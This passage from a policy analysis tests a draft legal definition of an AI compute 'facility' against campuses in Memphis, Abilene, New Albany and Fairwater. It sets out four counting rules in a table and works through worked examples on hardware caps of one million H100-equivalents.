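Suppose a company has 700,000 H100e in one hall and plans another 400,000 in a second hall 3 miles away. Under clause 3, the two are one facility of 1,100,000 H100e, which exceeds a cap of 1 million. The company could ask for a ruling and show that the halls will have different customers, separate staff and no fast link. If the regulator agreed, each hall would comply. To add a link later, the company would have to report it under clause 6, and the ruling would lapse because the facts had changed.

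Under clause 1, selling the second hall to an independent competitor would also separate it from the first, but selling it and leasing it back would not.

If the second hall were 7 miles away (about 11 kilometers), only clause 4 could make it part of the facility. The regulator and the company would argue about whether the halls were a single project. The definition therefore moves the hard cases to longer distances and makes them rarer, but some remain.

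Clause 3 is also vague about what it means to run halls separately. A drafter could add a list of facts that count as proof, but this would give companies a checklist to design around.

### Four campuses under four rules

The table shows how many facilities there would be under simpler rules. Memphis includes Gun Range and Spam, and Abilene includes Microsoft's two unfinished buildings. Under the fence-line rule, everything on one continuous piece of land counts as one facility. The one-mile rule adds any AI hall within a mile of another, whoever owns it. In the third column, the company that owns the chips is assumed to control them. "Unsettled" means public facts aren't enough to determine the number.

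| Campus | Fence line | One mile | Common control within 10 km | High-capacity connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | Unsettled: Spam has no confirmed address | Unsettled: Gun Range is close to the limit | 2: Colossus 1 is too far from the rest | Unsettled: SpaceX has not described a link to Colossus 1 |
| Abilene | 1: the two campuses adjoin | 1: the buildings are close together | 2: Oracle and Microsoft own separate chips | Unsettled: a link between the two companies' halls would join them |
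| New Albany | Unsettled: the count depends on parcel lines | Unsettled: the count depends on gaps between companies' halls | 4: Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google each control their own chips | Unsettled: not every company's links are known |
| Fairwater | 2: the sites are in different states | 2: the sites are about 700 miles apart | 2: the sites are far beyond 10 km | 1: a dedicated AI network joins them |

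Seven of the 16 cells are unsettled. A land survey could settle most of those in the first two columns, but settling those in the last column requires network records. Every cell in the third column has a number, partly because of the assumption about chip owners. At Abilene, though, the count would still be two if OpenAI rather than Oracle controlled the first campus.

The 10-kilometer limit also gives clear results because none of these sites is very close to it, whereas the one-mile limit falls among the buildings in Memphis. A precise limit makes a rule predictable only if few sites are near it, but companies would start building near it once it became law.

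The illustrative definition would probably produce the same counts as the third column, unless SpaceXAI could prove that it ran some of the newer Memphis sites separately. It would therefore count Fairwater as two facilities. Epoch AI estimates 769,000 H100e at the Atlanta site. Adding the 446,000 in Wisconsin brings the total to 1,215,000, which exceeds a cap of 1 million. Microsoft would have to report any new link between the two sites, but it could keep training one model across both.
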